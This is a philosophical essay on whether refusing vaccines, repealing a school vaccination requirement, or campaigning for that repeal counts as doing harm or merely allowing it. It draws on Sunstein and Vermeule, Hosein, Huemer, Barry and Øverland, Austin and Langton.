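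For most healthy people, the duty to be vaccinated hardly depends on whether we think of vaccination as rescuing others or as refraining from harming them. According to Giubilini, fewer than one in a million people who receive the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine have an anaphylactic reaction, its most serious side effect. Measles kills about one in 5,000 of those who catch it in rich regions and about one in 100 in poor regions. *The moral obligation to be vaccinated* (2018) defends vaccination as a collective easy rescue, and the duty of easy rescue is enough to require a safe injection. The two models would have different implications for a vaccine with serious risks.

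The two answers also differ on what parents may do for their own children. The paediatrician Robert Sears wrote in *The Vaccine Book* that we can't really fault parents who think vaccines are too risky and put their own children first. Navin (2013), in *Resisting Moral Permissiveness about Vaccine Refusal*, accepts for the sake of argument that refusing some vaccines is good for a child, and that parents may give their child's interests extra weight. But he objects that this permission applies only to the general duty to do good to others. It doesn't entitle parents to be negligent about harming people, or to benefit unfairly from other people's efforts.

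The unfairness concerns herd immunity, the protection everyone gets when enough people are immune that a disease can't spread far. Someone who relies on it without contributing, when she could contribute at little risk, is a free-rider. This gives people a reason to vaccinate even if they would never have infected anyone, but a complaint about not doing one's share doesn't show that a free-rider harms anybody.

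Navin cites a 2008 measles outbreak in San Diego as an example of actual harm. An unvaccinated boy caught measles in Switzerland and infected children at his school and in his paediatrician's waiting room, including a baby. Three quarters of the people infected in the outbreak were unvaccinated for nonmedical reasons. The rest couldn't have protected themselves.

### Who is to blame?

The boy in San Diego did harm in the doctrine's sense, but nobody should blame a child for catching measles on holiday. Any blame belongs to adults and is hard to divide among them.

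Jamrozik and colleagues separate responsibility for refusing a vaccine from responsibility for the harm that results. Two families may take the same risk, and luck may determine which of them ends up in a chain of infection that reaches someone vulnerable. The last person in the chain, who infects the victim directly, is in many respects no more blameworthy than the first. The risk each person imposes also depends on other people's immunity, because a lone refuser in a well-protected population will rarely infect anyone. Jamrozik and colleagues admit that they have only partial solutions to the problem of dividing blame among refusers.

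People who pass on an infection often don't know they have it. Measles, for example, is contagious for several days before the rash appears. Their ignorance is a good defence against the charge of knowingly infecting someone, but they still infected someone, just as John still pushed the cart into Tom even if he did so unknowingly. And parents who don't know that their child is infectious today may well have known, when they refused the vaccine, that she might be one day. Navin allows that blameless ignorance about how vaccines work can lessen the blame for refusing them.

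Another defence is that other people could have protected themselves. An essay by the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, defends the intuition that exposing unvaccinated people to COVID-19 is less bad if they chose not to be vaccinated. Navin similarly thinks a free-rider who catches measles shares responsibility with whoever infected him.

This defence works for adults who turned down a vaccine that would have protected them, but not for babies who are too young for one or people whose immune systems are too weak. Another of the Prindle Institute (2021) essays adds that children can't choose a vaccine without a parent's permission. Those parents may share the blame for a child's illness, but the child has not accepted any risk. Barry and Lazar argue similarly about lockdown that most people, especially the disadvantaged, can't avoid exposure without other people's cooperation.

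### Can one refusal harm anyone?

The most serious recent objection is that a single refusal makes no meaningful difference. Roland Pierik and Marcel Verweij argued in *Inducing Immunity?* (2024) that refusing a vaccine harms others mainly by undermining herd immunity. They rely on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows governments to restrict liberty to prevent harm to others.

Bernstein (2026), in *Herd Immunity and the Harm Principle*, replies that herd immunity fails only if a great many people refuse. A villager who takes a sledgehammer to a half-built communal well each night does harm, because he weakens it. Someone who refuses a vaccine is more like one of Derek Parfit's thousand torturers, each of whom adds a negligible amount of current to a shock that is agonizing in total. Bernstein thinks no single torturer's contribution is large enough to count as a harm.

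The comparison with the torturers is less convincing for infection itself. Each case of measles is caught from a particular person, whereas no victim's pain can be traced to one torturer. Refusing vaccination carries a small chance of causing a whole case of measles, rather than making everyone imperceptibly worse off. Bernstein's objection concerns only the effect on herd immunity, and he leaves open that mandates may be justified where vaccination rates are so low that one unvaccinated person puts others at high risk. Where rates are high, that risk may be too small to justify much coercion.

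Verweij and Pierik (2026) concede in *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?* that the causal link between one refusal and one case of measles is very weak. They now argue that protection against serious infection is itself a basic interest of children, so forgoing it wrongs children and other vulnerable people even if nobody falls ill. They also propose adding up several small harms, including the risk of infecting others and the bad example a refusal sets, and asking whether a mandate is proportionate to the total.

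Adding up the harms seems reasonable. But if protection is a basic interest, then failing to give someone protection she is entitled to counts as harming her. Treating protection this way may be sensible for deciding which laws are justified, but it gives up the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it.

Some writers justify vaccine mandates as defence against people who threaten others. Uwe Steinhoff objects in *The Case against compulsory vaccination* (2024) that unvaccinated people are only a statistical threat, and that we may not use against them the harsh measures we may use against an actual attacker. This is a strong argument against forcing an injection on someone who has no infection and may never have one. It is weaker against milder measures, since speed limits also restrain many drivers who would never have hit anyone. But a school that excludes an unvaccinated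 child imposes a real loss on her, and usually she would not have infected anybody.

### Other people, nature and one's own choices

Only some public health rules stop people from harming each other. In September 2020, students at Manchester Metropolitan University were effectively banned from leaving their accommodation. John and Curran (2021), in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*, point out that most of the students were at little risk from the virus themselves. The main reason to confine them was the danger they posed to others.

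John and Curran contrast this with an imaginary law that requires all women between 50 and 70 to have a mammogram every two years. Even if every woman would benefit, a woman who misses her appointment harms nobody else. The law would protect women from their own choices, and it seems much harder to justify than confining the students, even though the students gained almost nothing from it.

A rule that schoolchildren must have a tetanus vaccine protects them from bacteria that live in soil and enter the body through wounds. Nobody catches tetanus from a classmate, so if a child dies of it because her parents refused the vaccine, no other family has harmed her. Her parents have failed to prevent her death, which may be a terrible failure given what parents owe their children.

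People who want a rule often try to present it as preventing harm to others. Bernstein mentions that supporters of motorcycle helmet laws in the United States soon began to cite the medical costs that injured riders impose on everyone else. If every such cost counts as harm to others, hardly any rule protects people only from themselves.

A school vaccination requirement can cover both measles, which spreads from person to person, and tetanus, which does not, so repealing it can have more than one kind of effect. The disease in the repeal example is contagious, so part of what the 50,000 families gain is the freedom to expose other people's children to it. That is harder to justify than declining to help those children. Some of the 20 who die may be children whose parents turned down the vaccine after the repeal, and others may be babies too young to have it.

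## When a government lifts a restriction, does it do harm?

Someone who gives a baby measles does harm, even if she doesn't know she is infectious. A legislature that repeals a vaccination requirement stops making schools turn unvaccinated children away, but it doesn't infect anyone. Whether children then catch measles depends on their parents' choices and the spread of the virus. The legislature therefore seems only to allow the deaths that follow, which would leave it with less to justify. Some legal scholars, however, think governments can't use this defence.

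### A choice between packages

Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) made the best-known version of their argument in a debate about the death penalty. *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* starts from a study's estimate that each execution in the United States prevents about eighteen murders. If that is right, they argue, a state that refuses to execute murderers condemns many innocent people to death.

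Other scholars immediately disputed the evidence. Richard Berk found that it became much weaker when he left out Texas, which executes more people than any other state. In a reply in the same journal issue, *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, Steiker (2005) called the studies highly suspect. Sunstein and Vermeule ask what would follow if executions deterred murder, without insisting that they do, so the eighteen murders matter here only as background to the argument.

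Suppose a government can choose between two packages of policies against murder. Package A includes prison sentences and programmes to stop released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. A private bystander can leave everyone alone, but the government will be running some policy whichever package it chooses. When a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a homeowner's air, for example, it gives the factory a right to pollute.

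Sunstein and Vermeule also imagine an absolute monarch who has written all the laws on homicide and self-defence. When her subjects start killing each other, she says that, as a free person, she would rather not intervene. Her response is absurd because she has already set the terms on which they live.

They add that even if we could separate a government's acts from its omissions, the difference would matter little. One good reason to ask less of private people is that a duty to prevent every harm would leave them no life of their own, but an official who ignores domestic violence can't complain that enforcing the law would intrude on her liberty.

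In the repeal example, the legislature chooses between a package with the vaccination requirement and a package without it, and the second brings 20 more deaths over ten years. On this view, it doesn't matter that the legislature gets there by lifting a rule, so it can't defend itself by saying that it merely stopped doing something. The repeal isn't necessarily wrong, though. Sunstein and Vermeule accept that a government may build a highway knowing that some of the workers will die, if the benefits are large enough, and someone could make the same argument for freeing 50,000 families a year from the requirement.

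### Three replies

Hosein's *Doing, Allowing, and the State* answers that this argument targets the distinction between acts and omissions, which, as Foot had noticed, differs from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A driver who has strayed onto the pavement must turn the wheel to avoid killing a pedestrian. Likewise, a state must pay for courts and inspectors to avoid jailing innocent people, and it must pay for police to prevent burglaries. Both take a lot of activity, but only in jailing innocent people would the state itself do the harm.

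The state acts under both Package A and Package B, but it kills people only under Package B. We can say only that fewer people would have died if the state had chosen differently under Package A, where there are more murders. The same is true of a driver who refuses to run over one person to reach five who are drowning, and he hasn't killed the five.

This seems to me a good answer to Sunstein and Vermeule, but it offers little help to a legislature that repeals a vaccination requirement. State employees carry out executions, whereas no official kills anyone whether the legislature keeps the requirement or repeals it. The legislature still needs some reason to think that removing a protection merely allows harm rather than doing it.

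Hosein's next reply is that other people's choices limit the state's part in a death. If I accidentally trip someone at an airport, and she misses her flight and a stranger murders her in the departure lounge, she would have lived had I not tripped her. The murderer is still responsible, because he could have chosen not to kill her. States can be complicit in private killings, as Sudan's government was when it armed the Janjaweed militia for raids in Darfur. But having some effect on who gets killed isn't enough for complicity. If it were, churches, banks and sports clubs would be complicit in murders too.

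He also mentions a state that decides not to require seatbelts. It can foresee that more people will die, but they decide for themselves whether to wear a belt, and this reduces the state's responsibility. That would be a fair comparison if the vaccine protected only the adults who chose to have it, but a baby who catches measles from another family's child has made no such choice. The other child's parents did make a choice that came between the vote and the baby's death, but the legislature had just permitted that choice, which isn't true of a murderer's.

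The last of the three replies is that not forbidding something isn't the same as authorizing it, especially when the state holds back out of respect for people's rights. No law stops adults from refusing to speak to their elderly parents, but nobody concludes that the state approves. The polluting factory is different because the homeowner asks a court to stop the pollution and the court refuses. A repeal falls between these two cases. After it, the parents of a vulnerable child can't demand that the school keep her unvaccinated classmates out. But the law could still let them sue someone who knowingly sent a contagious child to school, so the legislature has authorized a risk of infection without authorizing anyone to infect her.

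Hosein also considers an argument that could be a stronger objection to the repeal. If you tie my hands while someone attacks me with a baseball bat, you share responsibility for my broken legs. States also limit everyone's ability to protect themselves to some extent, because they forbid people to take the law into their own hands. He answers that a state wrongs nobody by imposing such limits fairly in order to make everyone safer. But suppose the law requires a child with a weak immune system to attend school and no longer requires her classmates to be vaccinated. Her parents would deny that this arrangement makes her safer. Their complaint is weaker if they may teach her at home, though not every family can afford to.

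### Foreseen deaths and the duty to protect

Steiker thinks executions are a distinctive wrong because the state kills on purpose, whereas it doesn't intend the murders it fails to deter. This is a serious objection to the death-penalty argument, but it is less useful for judging the repeal, since nobody intends a death whether the requirement is kept or repealed. It does give us a reason not to call the repeal murder.

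Enoch, in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007), argues that the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm has no moral significance of its own when the agent is a state, whatever we think about individuals. One of his tests is whether a question would sound appropriate from someone deciding what to do. If you already know how many people will die under each option, he is inclined to think it inappropriate to ask how many of them you will have killed, and the question sounds even worse when a state is deciding.

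A health minister who responded to the forecast of 20 deaths by saying she only foresaw them would indeed seem to be missing the point. But some questions of this kind sound sensible. A police chief planning a rescue should surely ask whether her own officers would be the ones shooting bystanders. As Hosein points out, we don't think a firefighter on duty may run over one person to reach five others.

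In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee agrees that doing and allowing are different but doubts that the difference excuses the state for harm it allows. In one of his cases, a guard in a wartime prison camp tells Sophie that her five children can go free if she shoots a prisoner called Bruno, who murdered her husband and escaped punishment. If she refuses, the children will stay in the camp, where they may well die. Sophie would be killing Bruno and only allowing her children's deaths, but it isn't obvious that she must refuse, because she has a duty to protect her children, as a government has a duty to protect its citizens.

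Hosein thinks that a duty to protect people can't tip the balance in this way, because it is also a reason not to harm them. A bodyguard who punches her employer has failed at her job, just as she would if she let a stranger punch him. Lee disagrees. He says that if I owe you money and steal from you, I have broken my duty not to steal, but I haven't yet broken my duty to repay you. The bodyguard seems the better comparison, because a thief can still pay his debts, but nobody can protect a man by attacking him. Still, this only means that a state's duty not to harm its citizens outweighs its duty to protect them, and failing to protect them can still be a serious wrong.

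Lee also mentions the US Congress's 1995 repeal of federal speed limits, after which a number of states raised their own. A 2009 study by Lee Friedman and colleagues attributed 12,545 road deaths over the following decade to the change. Lee thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much, because it seems to commit them to saying that the federal government killed these people and that even an absurdly low speed limit might be morally required.

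He himself thinks that a state holds its powers on certain conditions, and that people will sometimes die because the state keeps to them. He compares this to a father who sends his child to summer camp on condition that the staff get his permission before giving her any medicine, except in an emergency. The father knows that she may have to wait for treatment, but he may reasonably insist anyway. In the same way, citizens might refuse to let the state require medical treatment, knowing that some people will die as a result. Unlike the father, though, a family that wants the vaccination requirement repealed accepts a risk to other people's children as well as its own.

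### The requirement as a barrier

If a state can do harm or merely allow it, we can ask which of these a repeal is. The accounts of removing a barrier give different answers:

| Account | The legislature's part in the 20 deaths |
|---|---|
| Foot, as usually read | Allows them, because it removes an obstacle to an infection that it didn't start |
| Rickless | Allows them, if the infection already threatened the children |
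| Quinn | Does harm, because its most direct contribution is an action, the vote |
| Bennett | Does harm, if most other things the legislators could have done would have left the rule in place |
| McMahan | Allows them, if it provided the rule and the rule depends on continuing enforcement |
| Woollard | Does harm if the children had a claim to the protection that went beyond needing it, and otherwise allows it |
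| Hanser, Hall and others | Neither, because this is a third category, such as enabling harm |

Several of these answers depend on facts about the requirement that are less simple than they look.

The legislature wrote the rule, but the protection against infection comes from classmates whose parents had them vaccinated. The rule is like an order telling everyone to park across the path of a boulder. When the legislature withdraws the order, some owners drive their own cars away. But an unvaccinated child differs from a missing car, because if he catches the infection he can pass it to others.

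It is also unclear whether the requirement needs anything more from the state once it is in place. A statute stays in force even if everyone forgets about it, but the requirement protects nobody unless schools check records every year and turn some children away. By McMahan's test, it probably isn't self-sustaining.

Suppose a neighbouring state has the same requirement, except that it expires after ten years unless the legislature renews it. Bennett's test implies that the legislators there merely allow the deaths if they do nothing and let it expire, but do harm if they vote to repeal it a week earlier. It is hard to believe that an expiry clause could matter so much, so Sunstein and Vermeule seem right to be suspicious of the distinction between doing and allowing harm in this case.

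The rule was already protecting the children who were in school on the day of the vote. But the forecast covers ten years, and some of those who die may not have been born when the legislature voted. For them, the rule is more like a safety net that the jumper hasn't reached yet. This difference would matter on McMahan's test if the rule turned out to be self-sustaining after all, because the legislature might then do harm to the older children and merely allow the deaths of the younger ones.

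The last question is whether the children had a right to the protection. A child has a strong claim not to be infected by other people. It doesn't follow that strangers must accept an injection to make infection less likely, or that a legislature must keep every law that makes her safer. But a state that makes her go to school may owe her a reasonably safe one. On Woollard's account, we have to settle this question before we can say whether the repeal does harm. Supporters and opponents of the requirement already disagree about much the same question, so telling opponents that repeal "does harm" is unlikely to change their minds.

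### Starving Marvin

In the discussion so far, the starting point is the requirement, and the question is what happens when the state removes it. Opponents of the requirement see it as something the state does to people, backed by the power to keep a child out of school, just as a stay-at-home order is backed by police and fines. In their view, lifting such a rule ends an interference and takes nothing away from anyone.

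The philosopher Michael Huemer illustrates this baseline with a case quoted in Open Borders' *Killing versus letting die*. Marvin is in danger of starving. If he asks me for food and I refuse, I merely allow him to starve. But if he is on his way to a market where people would gladly trade with him, and he starves because I hold him back by force, I have killed him, or at least done something comparable. Huemer thinks the US government treats would-be immigrants in the second way, because it spends almost $13 billion a year keeping them out or expelling them.

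Restrictions on medicines raise the same issue. Jessica Flanigan, who defends compulsory vaccination, argues in her 2017 book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* that regulators should certify drugs but shouldn't forbid patients to take uncertified ones. A regulator who stops a willing company from selling a dying man an unapproved drug that he wants and that would save him looks a lot like the person holding Marvin back. Flanigan's two positions are reasonably consistent, because refusing a measles vaccine also endangers other people, while taking an untested drug mainly endangers the person who takes it.

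From this starting point, repealing a restriction is like letting Marvin go. Suppose Marvin infects a shopper at the market, and she dies. The person who let him go merely failed to prevent the infection. Likewise, the legislature would only be allowing the 20 deaths, however many people had come to rely on the rule.

Marvin's case is convincing partly because he threatens nobody. If he were contagious and I held him back for that reason, I would have a justification, and its strength would depend on how likely he was to infect someone and what I was making him give up. A school that excludes an unvaccinated child also lets the family end the exclusion, but only by accepting an injection they don't want.

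What the state is keeping people from also matters. The state provides places in public schools, so refusing a child a place is in one respect like refusing to give Marvin food. Forbidding private schools to admit the child is more like blocking the road to the market. A stay-at-home order is a clear case of blocking the road, so Huemer's argument is stronger against lockdowns than against a rule that covers only public schools.

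Even if a restriction interferes with people, the state may be able to justify it. *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown* argues that the usual arguments for restrictive lockdowns don't justify the nearly unanimous support those policies received, but it doesn't conclude that states should never impose them.

### Viruses restrict freedom too

Oberman (2022), in *Freedom and Viruses*, argues that restrictions can protect freedom as well as limit it, contrary to what their opponents often assume. He thinks this holds even if we count only obstacles that other people impose. Suppose the penalty for leaving home during a lockdown is a $1,000 fine. You can still go out, but if the police catch you, you can't also do whatever you needed the $1,000 for. A virus limits your freedom in the same way. You can go to a shop where the virus is in the air, but if you catch it, you can't also do the things you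 need to be healthy for, and if you die, you lose every freedom you would have had.

An obvious objection is that governments impose lockdowns, while viruses are imposed by nature. Oberman replies that in an epidemic people catch the virus from other people, most of whom know or should know that they might be spreading it. He thinks it doesn't matter that they usually don't intend to restrict anyone's freedom. If a tyrant walled in her population to control the movement of wildlife, they would still be unfree to leave.

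A lockdown that works could increase total freedom, or protect people who would otherwise have very little freedom. Oberman leaves vaccine mandates aside because they raise further questions about the body, though he thinks his argument helps to answer freedom-based objections to them. Lucas similarly argues in *Vulnerabilities in the Late Stages of the Pandemic* that a pedestrian can take responsibility for her own safety only if drivers have to stop at red lights.

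In the repeal example, if each person who dies loses 70 years of life, the repeal leads to the loss of roughly 1,400 years of life and frees families from the rule for a combined 500,000 years. That is about one day of life lost for each year that one family is free of the rule. Some people will think this is plainly worth it, and others will think it outrageous, especially since the lost time usually comes from someone outside the family that benefits.

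Oberman's argument shows that someone who cares only about freedom still has to count the freedom of people who fall ill. But it doesn't show that a legislature does harm by lifting a restriction. When a legislature lifts a lockdown, people who then infect others restrict the freedom of those they infect, and the legislature fails to stop them.

### When does a policy kill?

The verdict on the repeal so far depends on what we compare it with:

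| Starting point | Keeping the requirement | Repealing it |
|---|---|---|
| The law as it stands | Leaves everyone as they were | Makes the people who die worse off |
| No requirement | Interferes with 50,000 families a year | Ends the interference but leaves some people unprotected |
| The best available policy | Harms people if some other policy would be better | Harms people if some other policy would be better |

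None of these starting points is satisfactory on its own. If we start from the law as it stands, a state that never had a requirement does no harm, while a state that adopts one for a year and then drops it does, even if children in the two states end up in equal danger. Parents in the second state may have relied on the rule, for instance when choosing a school for a child with leukaemia. That would be a good reason to give them plenty of notice, but it can hardly be what distinguishes killing from letting die.

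Treating the absence of a requirement as the baseline assumes that we can say what people are entitled to before any law settles it. This assumption is plausible for Marvin's walk to the market but less so for a place in a public school.

Thomas Pogge uses the third starting point in his work on global poverty, and the argument about packages relies on something like it. Barry and Øverland, in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, show why it goes too far. Suppose 10,000 people a year die of poverty in a poor country that doesn't trade with a rich one. Free trade would reduce this to 6,000, and a more generous arrangement to 2,000. If the rich country agrees to free trade, it prevents 4,000 deaths a year. On Pogge's view it also contributes to the 4,000 further deaths that the generous arrangement would have prevented. Perhaps it should have chosen that arrangement.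 But if contributing in this sense were as bad as killing, the rich country would do better to refuse to trade at all, which can't be right.

Barry and Øverland were responding to claims that farm subsidies and tariffs in rich countries are killing people in poor ones. By their usual test, a country that poisons the fish its neighbours eat kills them, because an unbroken causal process connects its action to the victims. A tariff only blocks trade that would have kept people alive, so it enables their deaths.

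On this test, the repeal enables deaths too. The legislature acted by voting, but the vote didn't start the infection that spreads from person to person and kills the children.

Calling a policy killing also implies that force against those responsible could be justified, which people who use the word tend to overlook. We may normally use proportionate force to stop someone from killing an innocent person. Barry and Øverland point out that if tariffs killed people, the countries that impose them would seem to be open to attack, and perhaps some of their citizens would be too. Presumably most people who say that a repeal "kills children" don't think anyone may use force against the legislators who voted for it.

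The classification also affects how much good a policy must do to be justified. Suppose poverty kills 10,000 people a year in one country and 1,000 in another. A subsidy for producers in the first would save all 10,000 but double the deaths in the second to 2,000. Barry and Øverland think it plausible that we should pay the subsidy, although hardly anyone thinks we may kill 1,000 people to save 10,000. If lifting a restriction only enables harm, a government may likewise reopen hospitals to routine patients when this will save many more people than it exposes to a fatal infection.

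They add that enabling harm is harder to justify when other people do the harm, as when a country sells weapons to a brutal regime. A repeal also works through other people, some of whom will infect somebody. But the comparison with an arms dealer seems unfair, because the legislature doesn't give them the virus and few of them want to hurt anyone.

Marvin's case is a problem for this account. He dies of hunger, and no unbroken process runs from my grip on his arm to his starvation. I only kept him from the food that would have saved him, so by this test I seem to have enabled his death, yet what I did looks about as bad as killing him. If so, saying that a policy only enables deaths doesn't show that it is much easier to justify than killing. This applies both to a legislature that repeals a vaccination requirement and to a regulator who keeps a dying man from the drug that would have saved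 him.

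## Is speaking in public for a policy an act?

A legislature changes the law when it votes for a repeal. A speaker who campaigned for the repeal has no vote and only said things like "End the requirement now", so her defenders may reply that she only talked. J. L. Austin pointed out in his lectures *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that the contrast between saying and doing changes with the occasion. We say that people who only talked did nothing, but we count saying something aloud as doing something when we compare it with only thinking it.

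Giving a speech is plainly an act, and Austin's account helps us to say which acts the speaker performed and where they stopped.

### Three acts in one sentence

Suppose she says "End the requirement now" to a crowd that includes several legislators. Austin would distinguish three acts:

- The locutionary act is saying words with a particular meaning. She uses "the requirement" to refer to the school vaccination rule and "end" to mean abolish.
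- The illocutionary act is what she does in saying them. She urges the legislators to repeal the rule.
- The perlocutionary act is what she brings about by saying them. She might persuade one legislator and alarm a parent.

A speaker who says "I urge you to end the requirement" urges her listeners by saying it, but she can't persuade anyone by saying "I persuade you to end it". Austin warned that verbal formulas like these are unreliable tests of the difference between urging and persuading. A judge who heard the speech could tell that she had urged repeal, but would have to ask the legislators whether she had persuaded them.

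Austin thought that an illocutionary act, such as urging, succeeds only if the hearers understand what the speaker means and how she means it. He called this understanding uptake. If she rehearses the speech in an empty room, she urges nobody. But her hearers don't have to agree with her. Spewak's *Perlocutionary Silencing* notes that a speaker might "assert but not convince, vote but not elect".

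Listeners can even let someone talk and still stop her from making her case. In Spewak's example, a woman proposes a basic income of $1,000 a month and says it would reduce depression. Her questioner asks whether depression is a real problem, suggests that drug companies invented it, and then demands studies, so she never gets to defend the policy she has advocated.

It is less clear how many of the consequences of speaking belong to the perlocutionary act. Austin described the act in terms of effects on people's feelings, thoughts and actions. Spewak also includes events that result from those effects, so on his definition a child's death could be part of what the speaker did by speaking. Austin noted that we can often stretch the description of an act to cover its consequences. If a man moves his finger, pulls a trigger and kills a donkey, "he shot the donkey" is a correct answer to "What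 did he do?"

Austin found a natural break between what a speaker does and the consequences of her speech. Words like "urge" and "argue" describe what she did and leave out what came of it. If her hearers then do as she asks, that is a second act, performed by them. We can still say that she "got the legislature to repeal the requirement", but Austin observed that this wording credits the result to her and generally implies that she used some further means, such as inducements or personal pressure. It would greatly exaggerate her role in the repeal example, where the legislature would almost certainly have voted the same way without her.

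### Words that change a rule

Some people can change a rule just by speaking or writing. If a health minister with the legal power to suspend the requirement signs an order suspending it, schools no longer have to turn unvaccinated children away. She doesn't need to convince anybody. If the speaker read out the same order, the rule would stay in force.

Austin put both advocating a policy and enacting one in a class of utterances he called exercitives, which exercise powers, rights or influence. His examples include "urge" and "recommend" as well as "vote for", "enact", "repeal" and "veto". Arguing for a repeal is still different from repealing, and Austin's definition separates deciding that something is to be so from advocating that it should be so.

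*Conversational Exercitives* (McGowan 2004) uses "exercitive" more narrowly, for utterances that fix what is permissible. When a college president declares that students may not play loud music in the dormitories after 11 p.m., she makes it impermissible. A student who says the same thing doesn't change the rules, because he has no authority over them. The president's authority is also limited, since she can't make rules for another college or call a runner out in a baseball game.

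*Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech* (Langton, 2026) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between rules that impose duties and rules that give people powers, such as the power to make a will. Someone who fails to meet the conditions of a power-giving rule hasn't violated a duty, but his words have no legal effect. A citizen without the authority to repeal the requirement is in this position if he stands on the courthouse steps and declares it repealed. So is the minister if she says "End the requirement now" in a television interview, because she hasn't followed the procedure for repeal and is only urging it.

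A legislator who votes to repeal a restriction exercises power, even though the repeal passes only if enough colleagues vote the same way. She has a share in the decision, unlike someone who speaks for repeal at a rally.

### Constituting a harm and causing one

Authority also matters to whether speech can be a harm in itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on Langton's earlier work discuss utterances that unjustly deprive Black people of powers such as voting. If a legislature passes a law that only white people may vote, the act of passing it takes the vote from Black citizens, rather than causing them to lose it later. Philosophers say that such speech constitutes a harm, whereas a newspaper column in favour of the law could only help to cause one.

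In the repeal example, the legislature's vote constitutes the loss of a legal protection. A later vote to restore the requirement would constitute a loss of legal freedom for the 50,000 families. But no vote or speech can constitute a death from an infection, because the death also requires a virus and someone to pass it on. The speaker's connection to the 20 deaths is therefore causal at most. That is a weak defence by itself, because a poisoner's connection to a death is also only causal.

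Her speeches might constitute other kinds of harm. If she told a cheering crowd that doctors who vaccinate children are scum, she might immediately lower those doctors' standing with that crowd. A campaigner on the other side could do the same to parents who refuse vaccines.

### The minister, the adviser, the celebrity and the citizen

Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, argues that people who are not officials can also have the authority to set rules by speaking. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking has no official power to command him, but her expertise gives her words the force of an order. A quack has no expertise, but he can acquire a similar power if his patients treat him as credible.

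People can also gain authority by acting as if they had it. In one of Langton's examples, a group can't decide where to eat until someone picks a restaurant and tells another person to find two cabs. Nobody objects, so she is in charge. Other speakers borrow authority from elsewhere, as when a father tells his son that "boys don't cry" and so gives him an order by presenting it as what everybody does.

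Suppose, then, that different people publicly say "End the requirement now":

| Speaker | What she does in saying it | What she might change without persuading the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| A minister with the power to suspend the rule, using the required form | Orders | The rule itself |
| A scientific adviser | Advises | What officials who rely on her expertise think they ought to do |
| A celebrity | Urges | What devoted fans treat as acceptable |
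| An ordinary citizen | Urges | Perhaps what her friends treat as normal |

The celebrity is the hardest to classify. If his fans take his word as settling whether to vaccinate, he resembles Langton's quack. But he may only have persuaded them, in which case he has influenced their decisions without setting a rule. One way to tell is to ask whether they think a fan who vaccinates her child has broken a rule or just disagreed with him. In either case, his fans' support doesn't give him the power to repeal a law.

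Telling parents that they needn't vaccinate is also a different illocutionary act from urging a legislature to stop requiring vaccination. A campaigner could call for repeal and, in the same speech, beg every parent to vaccinate their children. An accusation that treats her as having advised parents against the vaccine would then be false, even if the forecast of 20 deaths were right.

Ordinary speakers do change the rules of conversation all the time. McGowan argues that these rules govern what is appropriate to say next, and that they adjust to what people have already said. If someone mentions something that presupposes she has children, and the conversation moves on to pre-schools and paediatricians, it would be odd for the other person to ask later whether she has any. If a speaker says "once we get rid of this useless rule" and nobody objects, it becomes a little harder to ask whether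 the rule is useless. The speaker doesn't need to hold office or intend this effect. But it only changes what people can comfortably say in that conversation, and a legislator can still interrupt.

### The case for calling it allowing

Someone who accepts all this might still think that the speaker merely allows the deaths. She doesn't touch anyone. She asks the state to stop turning children away from school, but she doesn't ask anyone to infect them. Her listeners can ignore her, whereas a person who is pushed can't ignore the push. And if the legislature only allows the deaths by repealing the rule, as several accounts imply, it is hard to see how she could be doing harm by suggesting the repeal.

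Bennett's case of a donor who phones his accountant to stop a life-saving payment to a village makes this argument look stronger. The donor's call is itself speech, and he has the authority to give the instruction. Suppose a friend had phoned the donor first and argued that he should keep his money. If the donor merely allows the villagers to die, it would be strange to say that the friend, who controls none of the money, kills them.

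The point about touching nobody is weak, since the woman who informs the Gestapo touches nobody either. The point about asking the state to stop is stronger, but it doesn't always hold. Suppose a lifeguard is about to swim out to a drowning man when someone on the pier talks him out of it. The person on the pier only asked the lifeguard not to do something, but he seems quite unlike a bystander who failed to help.

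The swimmer had a claim to the lifeguard's help, but the villagers probably had no claim to the donor's money. That may explain why we judge the two persuaders differently. On that explanation, the speaker resembles the person on the pier if the children had a claim to the requirement's protection, and the donor's friend if they had no such claim. We can't tell from her speech whether they had one.

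When a speaker offers her hearers only an argument, their freedom matters. But Austin mentions that one can also persuade someone by gently swinging a big stick, and a wealthy campaigner who threatens to fund a legislator's opponent leaves him less free. Where hearers are free, their freedom may reduce the speaker's responsibility for what they decide. It might also mean that she does no harm in the doctrine's sense, but she has still acted, just as the friend did by making a phone call.

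### Saying nothing

Silence is the omission that corresponds to advocacy. Suppose an epidemiologist who has read the forecast could reduce the chance of repeal by one percentage point by testifying against it, but she stays at home. Her silence leaves 0.2 expected deaths unprevented, the same number that the speaker's campaigning adds. Side effects aside, a consequentialist would see little difference between them. The doctrine of doing and allowing distinguishes them only if the speaker does harm, since the epidemiologist plainly only fails to prevent it.

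But silence can also communicate. Tanesini's *Eloquent Silences* describes a political dissident who says nothing when interrogators repeatedly ask her to name other activists. She refuses by keeping quiet, and they understand her. Tanesini thinks that silence used to communicate more often signals that something is wrong with a conversation than that the silent person accepts what someone said.

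Sanford Goldberg has defended a view closer to the old saying that silence means consent. According to a passage quoted in Jennifer Lackey's *Silence and Objecting* (2018), he held that people in a conversation may assume by default that someone who hears an assertion and stays silent accepts it. Lackey objects that the theory's worst shortcomings come from its disconnection from the actual world. Goldberg later defended the weaker claim that we may normally assume a silent person doesn't reject what was said, which Klieber also disputes in *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (2024).

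People often keep quiet because speaking would be dangerous or useless. Goldberg accepts in *Silence Misinterpreted* that this is typical under oppression, but replies that the assumption is only a default. He adds that it helps explain why silencing people wrongs them, because others then treat them as agreeing.

Even if Goldberg is right, his principle covers conversations, and most political speech isn't conversation. If an epidemiologist watches the speaker on television and says nothing, nobody can infer anything from her silence. But if the speaker told a small committee that the disease had disappeared, and she sat at the table and said nothing, the members might reasonably take her silence as a sign that the claim was true.

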